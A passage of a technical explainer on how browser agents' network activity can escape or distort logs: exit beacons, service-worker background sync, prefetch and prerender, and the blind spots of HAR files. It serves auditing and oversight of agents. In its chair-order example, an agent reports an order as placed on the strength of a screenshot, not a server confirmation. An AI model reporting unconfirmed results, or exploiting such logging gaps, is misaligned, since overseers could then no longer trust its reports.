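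| Closing the tab | visibilitychange, usually followed by pagehide | A summary of the visit |
| Killing the browser process | None | Nothing new |

The browser fires visibilitychange when a page becomes hidden or visible again, and pagehide when the tab leaves the page. Pagehide may never fire, so a script can't rely on it to report the end of a visit. Chrome for Developers' *Page Lifecycle API* advises developers to treat a page becoming hidden as the likely end of the session and to send any remaining analytics then. Scripts once used an older event, unload, for this purpose, but according to Chrome for Developers' *Deprecating the unload event*, it is extremely unreliable and Chrome is phasing it out.

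One visit can produce several end-of-session reports. *Don't lose user and app state, use Page Visibility* (2015) recommends that a site end the session whenever its page becomes hidden and start a new one when it becomes visible again. If an agent compares prices by switching ten times between two shops' tabs, it hides each page five times. Each shop could then receive five end-of-session reports for what looks like one visit in the recording, unless its server combines them.

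An agent's tab switches don't always have this effect, because automation software can keep every tab marked as active. In that case, pages that the recording shows in the background never receive the event, and the shops get no report until the agent leaves their pages.

Hidden pages can keep running and sending data, although the browser may freeze them to save power. A frozen page's timers stop, so it can't send scheduled reports until the browser resumes it. The browser can also discard a hidden page to free memory, without firing an event that would let the page send a last report. Chrome tries not to discard pages with unsubmitted form input, so a form an agent has left open in another tab is fairly likely to survive.

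### Closing the browser or killing it

A log that stops when the agent finishes can miss the exit report even if the report reaches the server. For example, when the agent says its task is done, its program might save the recording and the network log, then close the tab. The page becomes hidden, its script calls sendBeacon, and the browser sends a summary of the whole visit a fraction of a second after the log ended. A log that stopped slightly later might contain the request but not the server's response.

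Killing the browser can prevent a page from creating its final report, because the page's code gets no chance to run and any scroll and click data still in its memory is lost. Agent developers may do this unintentionally. Playwright warns that its command for closing a browser is "similar to force-quitting the browser" and advises developers to first close the browser context, which holds a session's pages. Its command for closing a single page skips the page's beforeunload handlers by default, according to Playwright's *Class Page.CloseOptions*. *Beaconing in Practice* describes how boomerang, a script that measures page performance, uses both beforeunload and pagehide to send its final report. Skipping beforeunload gives such a script one fewer chance to send it.

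A report sent as a keepalive request can continue after its page closes, but even a normal browser shutdown can cut it off. According to Microsoft, Edge by default immediately cancels unfinished keepalive requests when it shuts down, though an administrator can make it wait a set number of seconds instead.

Exit reports also get lost in ordinary use. Kenny, in *The fetchLater API Origin Trial*, notes that the visibilitychange and pagehide events sometimes never fire, especially on mobile devices. Speed Kit's *unload beacon reliability benchmarking strategies for minimal data loss* says developers should expect to lose at least 10 percent of exit beacons. Speed Kit, which sells website acceleration, measured this itself. An agent's browser that is always force-quit could lose far more.

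A missing exit report is weak evidence about the page. The page may have had no analytics, or it may have sent a report after the log stopped. The browser may also have cancelled the report, or the agent's program may have killed the browser before the page could send one. To capture the report, an operator can close the tab, then leave the browser and the log running for several seconds.

### Reports prepared in advance

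A newer command, fetchLater, lets a page give the browser its final report in advance. The browser sends the report when the visit ends, without needing to run the page's code at that moment. MDN's *Window* shows how a script can cancel a waiting report and replace it with an updated one. As an agent scrolls from a quarter to three quarters of the way down a page, the script could keep updating the scroll depth in the report so that the browser sends only the last figure.

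A page can also set a delay, such as one minute, after which the browser sends the report even if the page is still open. The browser may send it earlier or later to group several reports together. The logged time of such a request is therefore weak evidence of when the agent did what the report describes.

Chrome and Edge have supported fetchLater since April 2025, but Firefox and Safari do not support it. Web Platform DX's *fetchLater* puts its use at about 4 percent of page loads, based on Chrome's figures, so a browser agent that opens dozens of pages could easily load one that uses it. Within each tab, reports waiting to be sent to any one site can total at most 64 kibibytes, and a frame from another site gets only 8 kibibytes by default.

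The fetchLater command should make exit reports more reliable, but not easier to observe. Chromium's *fetchLater API*, written during the trial period, listed no retry after a network failure and no recovery after a crash. It also noted that Chrome's developer tools did not show these requests. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2025), written shortly before the launch, still listed no integration with those tools. The tools may show these reports now, but anyone using them to look for the last report from an agent's visit would need to test that first.

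### Scripts that run without a page

A service worker is a script that a site installs in the browser. It can run separately from the site's pages. Sites use service workers to load faster, work offline and receive notifications.

To install a service worker, a page's code gives the browser the address of the worker's script. The browser downloads the script over a secure connection and runs its installation code, which often stores files for offline use. It then activates the worker, normally once no older version is in use. None of this requires the user's permission or changes the screen, so an agent can acquire a new service worker just by opening a site.

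The browser starts the worker when it has an event to handle, such as a request from one of the site's pages, and stops it once it is idle. The worker stays installed in the browser profile after the agent closes the site's last tab. A later event can therefore start it again, although a reviewer who sees every tab close could reasonably think that the site can no longer run code in that browser.

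Background Sync uses this ability to send data that a page could not send earlier. *Proposal for a Web Background Sync API* (mek, 2015) gives the example of an email or instant message written during a connection failure. Without Background Sync, a site could keep the message in an "outbox" but could send it only while one of the site's pages was open.

WICG's *Web Background Synchronization*, a draft specification from a web standards community group, includes a chat program that works in much this way:

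1. The agent clicks "Send" while the browser is offline, and the page's request fails.
2. The page saves the message in an outbox, usually a database in the browser profile.
3. The page registers a sync with the browser under a name such as "send-chats".
4. The connection returns, and the browser starts the worker and gives it a sync event.
5. The worker reads the outbox and sends the message to the server.
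6. If this succeeds, the worker deletes the message from the outbox. If it fails, the browser may try again later.

WICG's example code skips the first attempt to send and puts every message straight in the outbox. When the browser is online, the sync event follows with no noticeable delay. In either version, one of the site's pages must be open when the sync is registered, but none needs to be open when the message is sent.

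The number of requests may not match the number of messages. According to Chrome for Developers' *Introducing Background Sync*, five messages sent offline under the same sync name trigger only one sync event. In WICG's example, the service worker then sends the whole outbox in one request. A reviewer who counts requests could conclude that an agent sent one message when it sent five.

Retries can also cause one click to send the same message more than once. In WICG's example, the worker deletes messages only after it receives an answer. If the server stores a message but the connection fails before its answer arrives, the worker will send the message again. The recipient could then see it twice unless the server recognises the duplicate. The recording would show one click whether the recipient saw the message once or twice.

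WICG lets each browser decide how many times to retry and how long to wait between attempts. Chrome waits for a connection and increases the delay after each failure. On the final attempt, the browser signals to the worker that it won't retry again, and the worker can then show a notification if the site has permission. The browser then removes the sync, but the message can remain in the outbox. Many sites would try to send it the next time someone opened the page.

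Only Chromium-based browsers fully support Background Sync. In Firefox or Safari, a site generally can't send the messages in its outbox until one of its pages is open. A message that a Chromium-based browser would send by itself could therefore stay unsent if the same agent did the same task in Firefox or Safari.

A delayed request can also reveal where the device has moved since the visit. The server receives the browser's IP address at the time the message is sent, not at the time the agent clicked. If the agent ran on a laptop that has since moved to a café, someone watching the café's network may be able to see which site the browser contacted, though not the encrypted message. WICG therefore advises browser makers to limit the number of retries and the length of sync events.

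### Other kinds of background work

Periodic Sync, Background Fetch and push can also run a service worker after its pages have closed, but their triggers differ from Background Sync's.

- **Periodic Sync** starts the worker from time to time to fetch fresh content, such as the morning's news. No unfinished action by the agent is needed. WICG's *Web Periodic Background Synchronization* is a draft, and only Chromium-based browsers have adopted the feature. Chrome also requires the user to have installed the site as an app.
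- **Background Fetch** handles large transfers, such as a film download or a video upload. The browser carries out the transfer itself and shows its progress outside the page, so a recording of the whole desktop may show it when a recording of the page does not. It too is limited to Chromium-based browsers.
- **Push** begins with the site's server. The server sends a message through a service run by the browser's maker, and the browser starts the worker to receive it. All the major browsers support push, though the user normally has to allow notifications first, and on iPhones the site must be on the home screen.

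Periodic Sync and push are unlikely in a new, temporary browser profile, because the agent would first have to install an app or allow notifications. They are more plausible when an agent works in the user's own browser, where the user may already have done both. In that case, their traffic is unrelated to the agent's task, even if it appears in a log of the same session. Background Sync, by contrast, can start in a new profile after an ordinary click on "Send".

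### A message that leaves after the recording

Suppose a user asks an agent to order 40 chairs through a supplier's chat page. The agent uses Chrome in a cloud service. At 14:02 the browser loses its internet connection, but the agent's program can still reach the model by another route. (If both used the same connection, the agent could still click "Send" if the model had already returned the typing and the click in one batch.)

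The agent clicks "Send" at 14:03. The page puts the message in its outbox and immediately shows it in the conversation, as many chat programs do. The agent takes a screenshot, sees its message, and reports that it has placed the order. The recording ends at 14:05, and the program closes the tab but leaves the browser running.

At 14:10 the user changes their mind and phones the supplier, who has received nothing and says there is no order to cancel. When the connection returns at 14:20, the browser starts the service worker, which sends the order. The supplier's server may date the message 14:20, when no recording was running and the agent had already stopped.

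A network log that ended with the recording would contain a failed request at 14:03, or no request if the page put the message straight into the outbox. To capture when the message was sent, the log would have had to run until at least 14:20 and include requests from service workers, which some tools miss.

The outcome depends on what the operator does with the browser after the session:

| After 14:05 | What happens to the order |
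|---|---|
| The browser keeps running | It leaves when the connection returns |
| The browser closes but the profile is kept | It waits at least until the browser runs again with that profile |
| The profile is deleted before 14:20 | It never leaves |

Operators often delete temporary profiles to protect users' data and to stop one session from affecting the next. In this example, deletion would remove the outbox, the service worker and the registered sync, so the browser could no longer send the order. The recording would still show the order in the conversation, and the agent would have reported it as placed.

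If the supplier's server had failed instead of the browser's connection, the browser would still count as online, so it would start the worker immediately, and the worker's request would fail. Later attempts might succeed. If the browser used up its retries before the server recovered, the order would stay in the outbox, and a user who reopened the chat page to check on it might send it without clicking anything.

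An operator can reduce the risk by checking for the server's confirmation, such as a delivery mark or an order number, before ending the session. The message text isn't confirmation, because the page can display it without contacting the server. If no confirmation appears, the operator must either keep the profile, which may let the message go out later, or delete the profile, which should permanently stop an unsent message. Deletion can't recall a message that has already gone out, including one whose confirmation was lost on the way back.

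## Which pages does the browser load that the agent never opened?

A browser can start loading a page before anyone clicks its link, so that the page appears faster if someone does. If the agent never clicks the link, the page doesn't appear on screen, but the site's server may still have received a request for it with the user's cookies attached.

### From a lookup to a hidden page

Browsers can prepare for a page to different degrees. MDN's *Speculative loading* and MDN's *Speculation Rules API* describe four:

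| Technique | What the browser sends | Does the page's code run? |
|---|---|---|
| DNS lookup in advance | A query for the server's network address, which doesn't go to the site | No |
| Preconnect | The lookup, plus the messages that open an encrypted connection to the server | No |
| Prefetch | A GET request for the page, but not for the images and scripts it uses | Only if someone opens the page |
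| Prerender | Requests for the page, its images and scripts, and any data the scripts ask for | Yes, in an invisible tab |

A lookup or a preconnect can put a server's name in a log even if the browser never requested a page from that server. Prefetch and prerender send the address of a particular page, so they are easier to mistake for a visit.

### How a site chooses the pages

Sites can request prefetching and prerendering through the Speculation Rules API, which works in Chrome and Edge but not in Firefox. The site adds a short list of rules to its page. A rule can name particular addresses or describe a pattern, such as every link to the same site except those containing "logout".

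Each rule also has an eagerness level. The web standard from WHATWG defines the levels loosely and leaves the exact triggers to browser makers. Chrome for Developers' *Prerender pages in Chrome for instant page navigations* (2022), last updated in January 2026, gives these triggers for desktop computers:

| Eagerness | When Chrome starts loading | Pages it holds at once |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | As soon as it reads the rule | 50 prefetched, 10 prerendered |
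| Eager | After the pointer has been on the link for 10 milliseconds | 2 of each |
| Moderate | After 200 milliseconds, or when the mouse button goes down, if sooner | 2 of each |
| Conservative | When the mouse button goes down | 2 of each |

With the lower three levels, each new page replaces the oldest one. An agent that hovers over ten links could trigger ten page requests, although the browser keeps at most two of the pages at a time. Conservative rules rarely load an unwanted page, because a click normally follows the press of the button.

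A rule that lists addresses is "immediate" by default, so it takes effect when the agent opens the page that contains it. A rule that uses a pattern is "conservative" by default. These triggers also change between Chrome versions. "Eager" meant the same as "immediate" until Chrome 143, but on phones an eager rule now takes effect 50 milliseconds after a link scrolls into view, even if the agent doesn't touch the link.

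Chrome can also prerender a page automatically when someone types in the address bar. It predicts the page from the browsing history and needs more than 50 percent confidence to prerender it. Chrome for Developers shows a browser in which typing "sh" prerenders Google Sheets. An agent typing the address of a shoe shop in that browser could load Google Sheets without opening it. This is unlikely in a new profile, which has no history to predict from.

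### A pointer crosses a link

Suppose an agent has signed in to its user's insurance account to download a certificate. The site uses an eager rule to prerender its own pages, and its menu lists "Cancel your policy" above "Documents".

1. The agent's program moves the pointer down the menu at 1,000 pixels a second. It crosses the cancellation link, which is 30 pixels high, in 30 milliseconds.
2. That is longer than 10 milliseconds, so the browser requests the cancellation page and attaches the user's cookies.
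3. The insurer's server logs a visit from the user's account and returns the page.
4. The browser loads the page in an invisible tab and runs its scripts, which can send requests of their own.
5. The agent clicks "Documents", and the browser discards the hidden page.

The recording shows the pointer moving down a menu and the right page opening. The insurer's log also contains a visit to the cancellation page by a signed-in customer, because the browser loaded that page without the agent opening it. A speculation rule with "moderate" eagerness would not have loaded it, because the pointer did not stay on the link for the required 200 milliseconds.

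Many agents make the pointer jump straight to its target, so it crosses no links on the way. Choudhary and colleagues could recognise their agent partly by its clicks with no mouse movement before them. But an agent is more likely than a person to leave the pointer resting on a link. It may move there to open a menu, or miss its target, and then take a screenshot and wait several seconds for the model's next action, which is well over 200 milliseconds.

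Mouse events sent by a program can trigger prefetching: in one of Chromium's own tests, they cause the browser to prefetch the linked page. An agent that calls a link's click function in JavaScript moves no pointer. Chromium's source code lists three signals from links: the pointer pressing, the pointer hovering, and a link's position in the visible part of the page. A scripted click gives none of them, so it should not trigger eager, moderate or conservative rules on a desktop computer, though immediate rules would still apply. This is an inference from the code, and no known experiment has tested it with AI agents.

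The automation software's version may matter too. Playwright places its pointer in the top left corner by default. According to makandra's *Heads up*, elements that appear under this unmoved pointer began to receive hover events in version 1.62. A link in that position might start to load before the agent acts, though makandra tested only the hover events.

### The label on the request

Browsers label these requests with a Sec-Purpose header, whose value is "prefetch" for a prefetch and "prefetch;prerender" for a prerender. According to http.dev, page scripts can't fake the label because they can't set headers that begin with "Sec-".

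A server can use the label to leave the request out of its visitor count. It can also refuse the request with an error code such as 503, which normally means that a service is unavailable, and the browser then drops the page. A 503 in an agent session's log may therefore mean that the server deliberately refused a page the agent never asked for.

A page's scripts can detect prerendering because `document.prerendering` is true while it happens, and the browser fires an event when the page is shown. An analytics script should wait for that event before it reports a page view, or it can count a page that nobody saw. MDN lists Google Analytics and New Relic as services that take prerendering into account, but Chrome for Developers warns that not every provider waits by default. Chrome also delays loading frames from other origins until the page is shown, which holds back most advertising.

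Some requests that load pages in advance carry no Sec-Purpose header. A site's own script can download the next page with the ordinary fetch command, and the browser can't identify that request as speculative. In an older prefetching method, a site marks a page or file with a link tag. Chromium's *Intent to Prototype* (2025) notes that Chrome was sending only an older header, "Purpose", with those requests, and proposes adding Sec-Purpose. Firefox used a third header, "X-Moz", until Mozilla replaced it in version 115. A search of logs from several browsers or years should therefore cover all three headers.

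### When loading a page changes something

A GET request is supposed to retrieve something without changing anything, so browser makers consider it acceptable to send one early. Many sites break this rule, and their servers act on the request even when it is only a prefetch. MDN lists addresses that are unsafe to prefetch, including those that log the user out, add an item to the cart, send a login code by text message, or use up one of the month's free articles. "Unsubscribe" and "delete" links can also be unsafe.

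If a site prefetches its "Log out" link while the agent's pointer rests on it, the agent's next click leads to a login page, and the recording doesn't show why. If a prefetched link triggers a login code, the user's phone receives a code that nobody requested, which looks like an attempted break-in.

WHATWG warns that on sites where users can post links for others to see, a malicious user could post the site's logout address. A rule that covers every link would then log other users out.

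A prerendered page can also be out of date by the time it appears. In another of MDN's examples, a product page prerenders the shopping cart while the cart is empty. The user adds an item, opens the cart, and sees the empty version. An agent that trusts its screenshot might add the item again, and the user would receive two. Sites can prevent this by refreshing the cart when it appears.

### Google Web Accelerator, 2005

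In May 2005, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that loaded pages in advance and kept copies on Google's servers. Within days, users of Backpack, an online organiser made by 37signals, reported that their pages were disappearing. 37signals traced the deletions to Google's program. According to *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the company's blog Signal v. Noise, the program was in effect clicking every link on the page, including "delete this".

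Backpack's links could show an "Are you sure?" prompt before deleting, but only when someone clicked them. Google Web Accelerator requested the links' addresses directly, so the prompt never appeared. Passwords didn't help either, because the program ran on the user's computer and, as Willison (2005) noted, loaded links inside password-protected applications.

*Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* (Hicks, 2005) describes a British programmer whose webmail account kept signing him out, apparently because Google's accelerator had followed the sign-out link. Google's Marissa Mayer told Hicks that the accelerator skipped addresses containing a question mark, on the assumption that links that performed actions would have one. She conceded that this assumption might be wrong.

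Accounts varied on which links the program followed. One reader of the 37signals post tried it on pages with delete links and lost nothing. Another found that it loaded a link after the pointer hovered over it for about half a second, much as a moderate rule does today.

The argument over blame was mainly about the HTTP standard, which a reader quoted under the post. Under the standard, GET requests should only retrieve data, and users can't be held accountable for side effects they did not request. Critics of 37signals relied on the first part, and its president, Jason Fried, accepted that deletions should technically use buttons instead of links. Bicking put more of the blame on Google because so many existing sites broke the rule. He pointed out that Mozilla's browser already prefetched pages safely, because it loaded only what a site had marked for prefetching.

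37signals blocked Google Web Accelerator by refusing requests with the X-Moz header. Google stopped offering downloads of the program within days. It gave limited capacity as the reason, according to MediaPost's *Google Puts Brakes on Accelerator* (2005).

### Safeguards since then

Speculation rules follow the approach that Bicking preferred, in which the site decides which links the browser may load early. One sample rule from Chrome for Developers excludes administration pages and "add to cart" links. Another, which Chrome for Developers says many sites could benefit from, prerenders any link on the site, without exceptions, after the pointer hovers over it for 200 milliseconds. A site that copied the second rule and had a delete link like Backpack's could lose its users' data in the same way. Because the link could load before the click, an "Are you sure?" prompt on the click would still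 not help, and an agent told to ask before deleting anything would have no chance to ask.

Preloading links to other sites is safer. Browsers prerender another site's pages only in limited cases, and never when the sites are unrelated. They prefetch those pages without the user's cookies, so the request can't act on the user's account there. If the user already has cookies for the other site, the browser doesn't use the prefetched page. Under WHATWG's standard, it still sends the request so that the first site can't find out whether the cookies exist. The log can therefore contain a page that the browser downloaded but could never have displayed.

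An operator can turn off Chrome's "Preload pages" setting to stop the browser from preloading pages based on speculation rules or address-bar predictions. The uBlock Origin extension turns this setting off automatically. Neither method stops a site's script from downloading pages with ordinary requests.

### What an address in the log proves

An address in a network log proves that the browser requested a page, but not that the agent opened or read it. An evaluator who counts an agent's navigations from the log can therefore include pages the agent never opened. Gruber (2005) made the same complaint about Web Accelerator, which he expected to fill sites' statistics with pages that users never opened.

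Deleting every labelled request from the log could remove pages the agent did open. When an agent clicks a link to a page the browser has already prefetched or prerendered, the browser normally uses that copy instead of requesting the page again. The only request for the page may then be labelled "prefetch". It may also appear in the log minutes before the click, since Chrome keeps prefetched pages for five minutes. The label shows how the request started, but a reviewer needs the recording to find out whether the page was later displayed.

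While the session is running, the browser also holds evidence of which prerendered pages were opened. It adds a prerendered page to the tab's history, the list behind the back button, only once the page has been shown. A page that was prerendered and then opened has a non-zero `activationStart` value, which the agent's software can read and save.

The log may also omit the prerendered page. According to ICS MEDIA's *Using the Speculation Rules API to speed up page transitions*, the Network panel in Chrome's developer tools shows the current page's prefetches but not its prerender requests, because the hidden page runs separately. To see those requests, a person has to switch the panel to the hidden page. In the insurance example, the log from the agent's page could omit the cancellation page even though the insurer's own log contained it.

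## What does an HTTP archive record, and what does it miss?

An HTTP archive, or HAR file, lists the requests and responses that a recording tool captured in a browser. It can contain the text of an autosaved draft or the address of a prefetched page, because the tool captures them inside the browser. But most tools record only particular tabs, so the file omits traffic from the rest of the browser.

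The HTTP archive (HAR) format began as a way to study how fast pages load. W3C's draft describes it as a way for browsers to export performance data. The draft is now marked "DO NOT USE" because the working group abandoned it without publishing it. Developers of browsers and testing tools adopted version 1.2 anyway, so a file made with one tool usually opens in another. *HAR Network Recording*, part of the documentation for the browser automation library Pydoll, lists Chrome's developer tools and Charles Proxy among the programs that can import HAR files.

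### One request in a HAR file

A HAR file is JSON text that contains a list of entries, one for each request, and usually a list of pages. The entry below, which is invented and shortened, comes from the expense claim in which an agent typed 1500, paused for two seconds, and corrected the amount to 150.

```json
{
  "startedDateTime": "2026-09-14T10:00:07.800Z",
  "time": 84,
  "pageref": "page_1",
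  "request": {
    "method": "POST",
    "url": "expenses.example/drafts/318",
    "headers": [
      {"name": "Content-Type", "value": "application/json"}
    ],
    "postData": {
      "mimeType": "application/json",
      "text": "{\"amount\":\"1500\"}"
    }
  },
  "response": {
    "status": 200,
    "content": {"size": 14, "text": "{\"saved\":true}"}
  },
  "timings": {
    "blocked": 2, "dns": -1, "connect": -1, "ssl": -1,
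    "send": 1, "wait": 78, "receive": 3
  },
  "_resourceType": "fetch",
  "_initiator": {
    "type": "script",
    "stack": {"callFrames": [
      {"functionName": "saveDraft", "url": "expenses.example/autosave.js"}
    ]}
  }
}
```

The screenshots never showed 1500, but the `text` line under `postData` records that the browser sent it. The status code 200 means the server accepted the request.

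The request took 84 milliseconds, and the browser spent 78 of them waiting for the server. A timing of -1 means a stage didn't apply. Here the browser already had an open connection, so it didn't need to look up the server's address or set up encryption. The `pageref` value links the entry to a page in the file's list of pages.

Fields whose names begin with an underscore are a tool's own additions to the format, so another tool's file may lack them. The export code that Chromium (2012) wrote for Chrome's developer tools adds fields such as the request's initiator, type and priority. It also removes anything after a "#" in the address. Browsers don't send that part to the server, but some sites use it to choose which view to display, so two views of a site can have the same address in the log.

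### Readable payloads and named scripts

The developer tools read each request before the browser encrypts it with TLS and each response after the browser decrypts it, so the payload is as readable in the log as it was to the page's code.

The browser also records what caused each request, called the initiator, which may be the page's HTML or a script. For a script, Chrome can record the stack, which lists the functions that were running when the request began and the files they came from. In the expense claim, the stack includes a function called `saveDraft` from the site's autosave file. This is good evidence that autosave sent the amount and that the agent did not press a save button.

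In the newsletter example, the stack could identify the company whose script sent the email address. The receiving server's name doesn't always identify that company, because one company's script may send data to another company, as CafeMedia's did to Yahoo. The stack is less useful when a site serves a copy of another company's script from its own server or combines many scripts into one file, because the file's address then points to the site regardless of who wrote the code.

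HAR files can be very long. Mughal, Bilal and Fatima (2026), in *Software Testing at the Network Layer*, recorded two pages on each of 18 sites, three times per page. One site made 2,684 requests per page load, 447 times as many as the site with the fewest. Third parties accounted for more than 20 percent of requests on 72 percent of the sites. A HAR file from an agent session with dozens of pages could contain tens of thousands of entries, so a reviewer would normally search it for the text the agent typed instead of reading it all.

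### Four ways to make one

The simplest way to make an HTTP archive is by hand, by opening Chrome's developer tools in a tab and exporting the requests listed in the Network panel. This suits someone reproducing a problem, but not an agent that works unattended. The panel also clears its list whenever the tab moves to a new page, unless the person has turned on "Preserve log".

Playwright can make the HAR file automatically. A developer supplies a file name when creating a browser context, and Playwright records all the pages in that context. According to Playwright's *Browser*, it saves the file when the context closes. Version 1.60 added two commands that start and stop a HAR recording without closing the context, according to Playwright's *Release notes*. Playwright's "minimal" mode keeps only what a test needs to replay the responses. It leaves out timings, cookies and page information,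 so it is a poor record of an agent's session.

A developer can also write a program that reads events from the DevTools Protocol. The browser sends an event when a request starts and more events as the response arrives, and the program combines them into entries. The program has to fetch the bodies with separate commands. This method gives the developer the most control, but the program must attach to every tab, frame and worker it should record.

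With a hosted browser, the provider can record the network requests. Cloudflare's *Browser Run adds Live View, Human in the Loop, and Session Recordings* (2026) announced recordings of page structure in April and mentioned network requests only for people watching a live session. Cloudflare's current documentation also lets developers retrieve the requests afterwards, if they turned recording on. Developers retrieve requests for one target at a time, typically one tab, and can choose HAR 1.2 as the format. If an agent used three tabs, a reviewer would need three HAR files and have to combine them by time.

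| | Chrome's developer tools | Playwright | Cloudflare Browser Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One file covers | One tab | All pages in one context | One target, typically a tab |
| Recording can begin | When someone opens the tools | At the context's creation, or later with version 1.60 | Only at the start of the session |
| The file becomes available | When someone exports it | When the context closes, or on command with version 1.60 | After the session, for 30 days |

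### Tabs and workers outside the log

A browser-side log covers only the parts of the browser the tool is attached to, and only from the moment it attaches. Chrome for Developers' *chrome.devtools.network* warns that some requests may be missing if someone opens the developer tools after the page has loaded, and advises reloading the page to get them all. This helps with a slow website, but less with an agent's session, because reloading shows what the page sends the second time and can erase a half-filled form. Cloudflare doesn't allow developers to turn on recording when they reconnect to an existing session, so someone who becomes suspicious halfway through can't start a log there.

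HTTP archives also often miss requests from new tabs. If an agent clicks a link that opens in a new tab, the first tab's developer tools don't list the second tab's requests. Playwright's recording does include them because, according to Playwright's *BrowserContext*, a page that another page opens belongs to the same context. If the agent's program creates a second context, the developer must set up recording for that one too.

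A program that uses the DevTools Protocol can ask the browser to attach it to new targets automatically and to pause each one until the program is ready. Without the pause, a new tab can send its first requests before logging begins. Chrome usually runs frames from other sites as separate targets, so the program must attach to and pause those too. An advertisement or payment form in such a frame could send data that a log of only the main page would omit.

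Workers are scripts that run separately from a page's main code. Steel, another hosted browser service, records workers' requests only if developers opt in, according to its *Changelog #032*. The same update fixed a fault that could lose recording data in busy sessions, and *Changelog #035* reports a later fix to network capture for dedicated workers, which each serve one page. A file with missing entries can look complete, so an operator who relies on such a log should first test it on a page that sends known requests from a worker.

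Service workers need a separate check because they can send requests when no page is open. Playwright began reporting their requests in version 1.57, and only for Chromium. The release note describes events that a developer's program receives and doesn't mention HAR files, so here too a test is the surest way to find out what the file contains. On Cloudflare, a developer can request network activity only for targets that also have a page replay. A service worker has no page to replay, so its requests may not be available this way, though Cloudflare's documentation doesn't say.

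When a log includes service worker requests, one download can appear twice. Playwright's *Service Workers* gives an example in which a page requests data.json, and the service worker intercepts the request and makes its own for the same file. Playwright reports both requests, but only the worker's can reach the network. A reviewer who counted both would wrongly conclude that the browser contacted the server twice. Chrome's export marks the page's entry as answered by a service worker, and can also record whether the response came from the network or from stored files.

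HTTP archive (HAR) files omit most of the browser's internal traffic. A tool attached to tabs doesn't record an update check, for example, because the check belongs to no tab. Traffic from the agent's own software is also missing if that software runs outside the browser. A HAR file could therefore be empty even while the software sends a screenshot to the model's provider every few seconds.

### Messages inside a WebSocket

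A WebSocket is a connection that a page and a server keep open so that either can send messages at any time. Chat programs and shared editors often use WebSockets. The browser opens the connection with a single GET request, and everything after that travels as messages, not as new requests. A tool that logged only requests could record an hour of chat as one GET request with none of the text.

Chrome's export solves this by adding a `_webSocketMessages` list to the entry. Each item contains the message, its time and whether the browser sent or received it. Playwright's HAR files included no WebSocket entries until version 1.61. Playwright merged the change in June (dcrousso, *feat(har): include WebSocket in .har*, 2026), and it uses the same list as Chrome. HAR files from older versions can't show that an agent sent no chat messages.

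Even in a complete file, WebSocket messages are easy to overlook. A reviewer looking for data that left the browser might keep only the POST requests, which would remove every WebSocket because its entry has the method GET. Binary messages appear in base64, an encoding that represents bytes as letters, digits and a few symbols, so a search for the agent's words won't find those words until someone decodes the messages. The `time` field also gives a duration in an entry, but in a WebSocket message it gives the moment when the message was sent or received.

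### Requests sent as a page closes

Pages often send beacons as the user or agent leaves them, which is when a browser-side log is least reliable. Chrome's developer tools for a tab close with the tab, so a person can't use them to export a beacon that the page sent as it closed. If the agent only follows a link in the same tab, the "Preserve log" setting can keep the beacon in the list of requests.

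Playwright writes the HAR file when the browser context closes. To record a last beacon, the operator has to close the page, wait, and then close the context. Even then, Playwright's documentation doesn't guarantee that the beacon will appear in the file. If the agent's program kills the browser instead of closing the context, the operator may lose the whole file, not just the last entry.

Closing the context can also change what the browser sends. The contexts that developers normally create don't write browsing data to disk, so closing one discards any message still waiting in a site's outbox. If the agent that ordered 40 chairs had worked in such a context, closing it at 14:05 to save the HAR file would have deleted the order before the browser could send it at 14:20. The newer stop command would have saved the file without deleting the order, but the log would still have ended 15 minutes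 before the browser sent the order.

### Cached responses and missing bodies

A HAR file can include requests that never reached a server because the browser answered them from its cache, which holds copies of files it downloaded earlier. For these requests, Chrome's export adds a `_fromCache` field and records the size of the response body as zero. The size alone isn't enough to identify a cached response, because Chrome also writes zero when the browser contacts the server and receives status 304, which means that the browser's copy is still current.

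An HTTP archive (HAR) can lack the bodies of requests and responses that the browser sent or received. Chrome's interface for developer-tool extensions leaves response bodies out of its HAR data for efficiency, so an extension has to request each one separately. Playwright includes them by default but can store them as separate files or omit them. It also has a setting that omits request content, and the archive would then show that the browser sent something but not the amount in the expense claim. A developer can also restrict the recording to certain addresses, which leaves out requests to all others.

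A log may leave out uploaded files. According to the protocol reference published by React Native, a framework for building mobile apps, the DevTools Protocol command for retrieving posted data omits the files in a multipart request, the usual format for a form with an attachment. If an agent attached its user's passport scan to a form, a log that used this command could contain the name typed beside it but not the scan.

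An HTTP archive can also miss response bodies, because Chromium holds them in a buffer of limited size and can discard older ones before a program asks for them. Chromium may also garble posted data that isn't ordinary text. According to a comment in the export code, the browser decodes posted data as UTF-8, the most common text encoding, whatever format the page declared. A tracking script that compresses its reports could therefore leave an entry that no reviewer can read, even though the receiving server could read the original report.

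Some omissions are deliberate. Chrome can produce a sanitised HAR file without cookies or authorization headers, which makes it safer to share. In the insurance example, such a file could contain the request for the cancellation page but not the cookies that linked that request to the user's account. It would still contain anything the agent typed into a form, because the sanitising code doesn't alter posted data.

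### Blocking service workers

Playwright can stop sites from installing service workers. The page's requests then go directly to the network or the browser's cache, so data.json appears in the log once instead of twice, and no worker can send requests after the last tab has closed. Playwright recommends the option to make tests faster and more predictable, but warns that a page that uses a service worker may behave differently without one.

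According to Playwright, many sites use service workers only to speed up loading, so blocking them makes little difference. The chair order is an exception. If the operator had blocked service workers, the supplier's page could still have put the message in its outbox and shown it in the conversation, but no worker would have sent it at 14:20. The page might have shown an error instead, and the agent might have tried again. The HAR file would accurately record that session, but it would be poor evidence of what the same agent would do in its user's ordinary browser.

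The option to block service workers applies to new installations. A worker already installed in the agent's profile from an earlier visit may keep running, so the option is most reliable in a fresh browser context. A different command, in the DevTools Protocol, makes the page's requests bypass an installed service worker without removing it. The worker may still run for other reasons, such as a push message or a delayed sync, and send its own requests.

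To record what an agent sends in ordinary sessions, an operator should leave service workers on and accept the duplicate entries. Blocking service workers makes more sense when comparing two versions of an agent on the same site, because a worker installed in one run can't then affect the next. An operator who blocks them should note the setting with the log, since a HAR file has no standard field for it and a later reader could wrongly conclude that the site has no service worker.

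## What does an intercepting proxy add?

An intercepting proxy is a program that decrypts, logs and re-encrypts web traffic between the browser and the network. Unlike most HAR files made in the browser, one proxy log can cover every tab, worker and extension, as well as requests from the browser itself and the agent's software, if their traffic goes through the proxy. But the proxy log contains less evidence of what caused each request.

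### How the proxy reads encrypted traffic

An intercepting proxy can read traffic protected by TLS. It sets up two encrypted connections, one with the browser and one with the site, and reads the data in between. An ordinary proxy passes encrypted data between the browser and the site without being able to read it.

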